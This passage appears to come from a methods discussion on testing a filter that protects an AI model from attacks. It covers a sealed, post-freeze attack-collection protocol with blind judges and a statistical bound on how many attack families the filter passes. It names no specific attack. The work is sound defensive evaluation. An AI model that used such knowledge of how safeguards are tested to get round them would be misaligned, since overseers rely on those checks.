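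For the fresh round, the custodian collects attacks that first appeared after the freeze and that work on the undefended assistant. Two judges who haven't seen the filter's scores decide which attacks fall outside the twelve original families. If fewer than three new families appear in six months, the custodian reports the scores without a verdict.

Suppose the second version passes its three sealed families and then four fresh ones. If a filter would pass a share p of all families, it passes n randomly drawn ones with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ to 5% gives a lower limit on p with 95% confidence. That limit is 37% after three passes and 65% after seven. Khurdi used the same calculation to show that even if none of five damaging tasks always fails, as many as 45% of all damaging tasks could. Real attack families are not random draws, so these limits are approximate. A filter would have to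 pass 29 families in a row to show in this way that it passes at least 90% of them, which would take almost ten years if three new families appeared each year.
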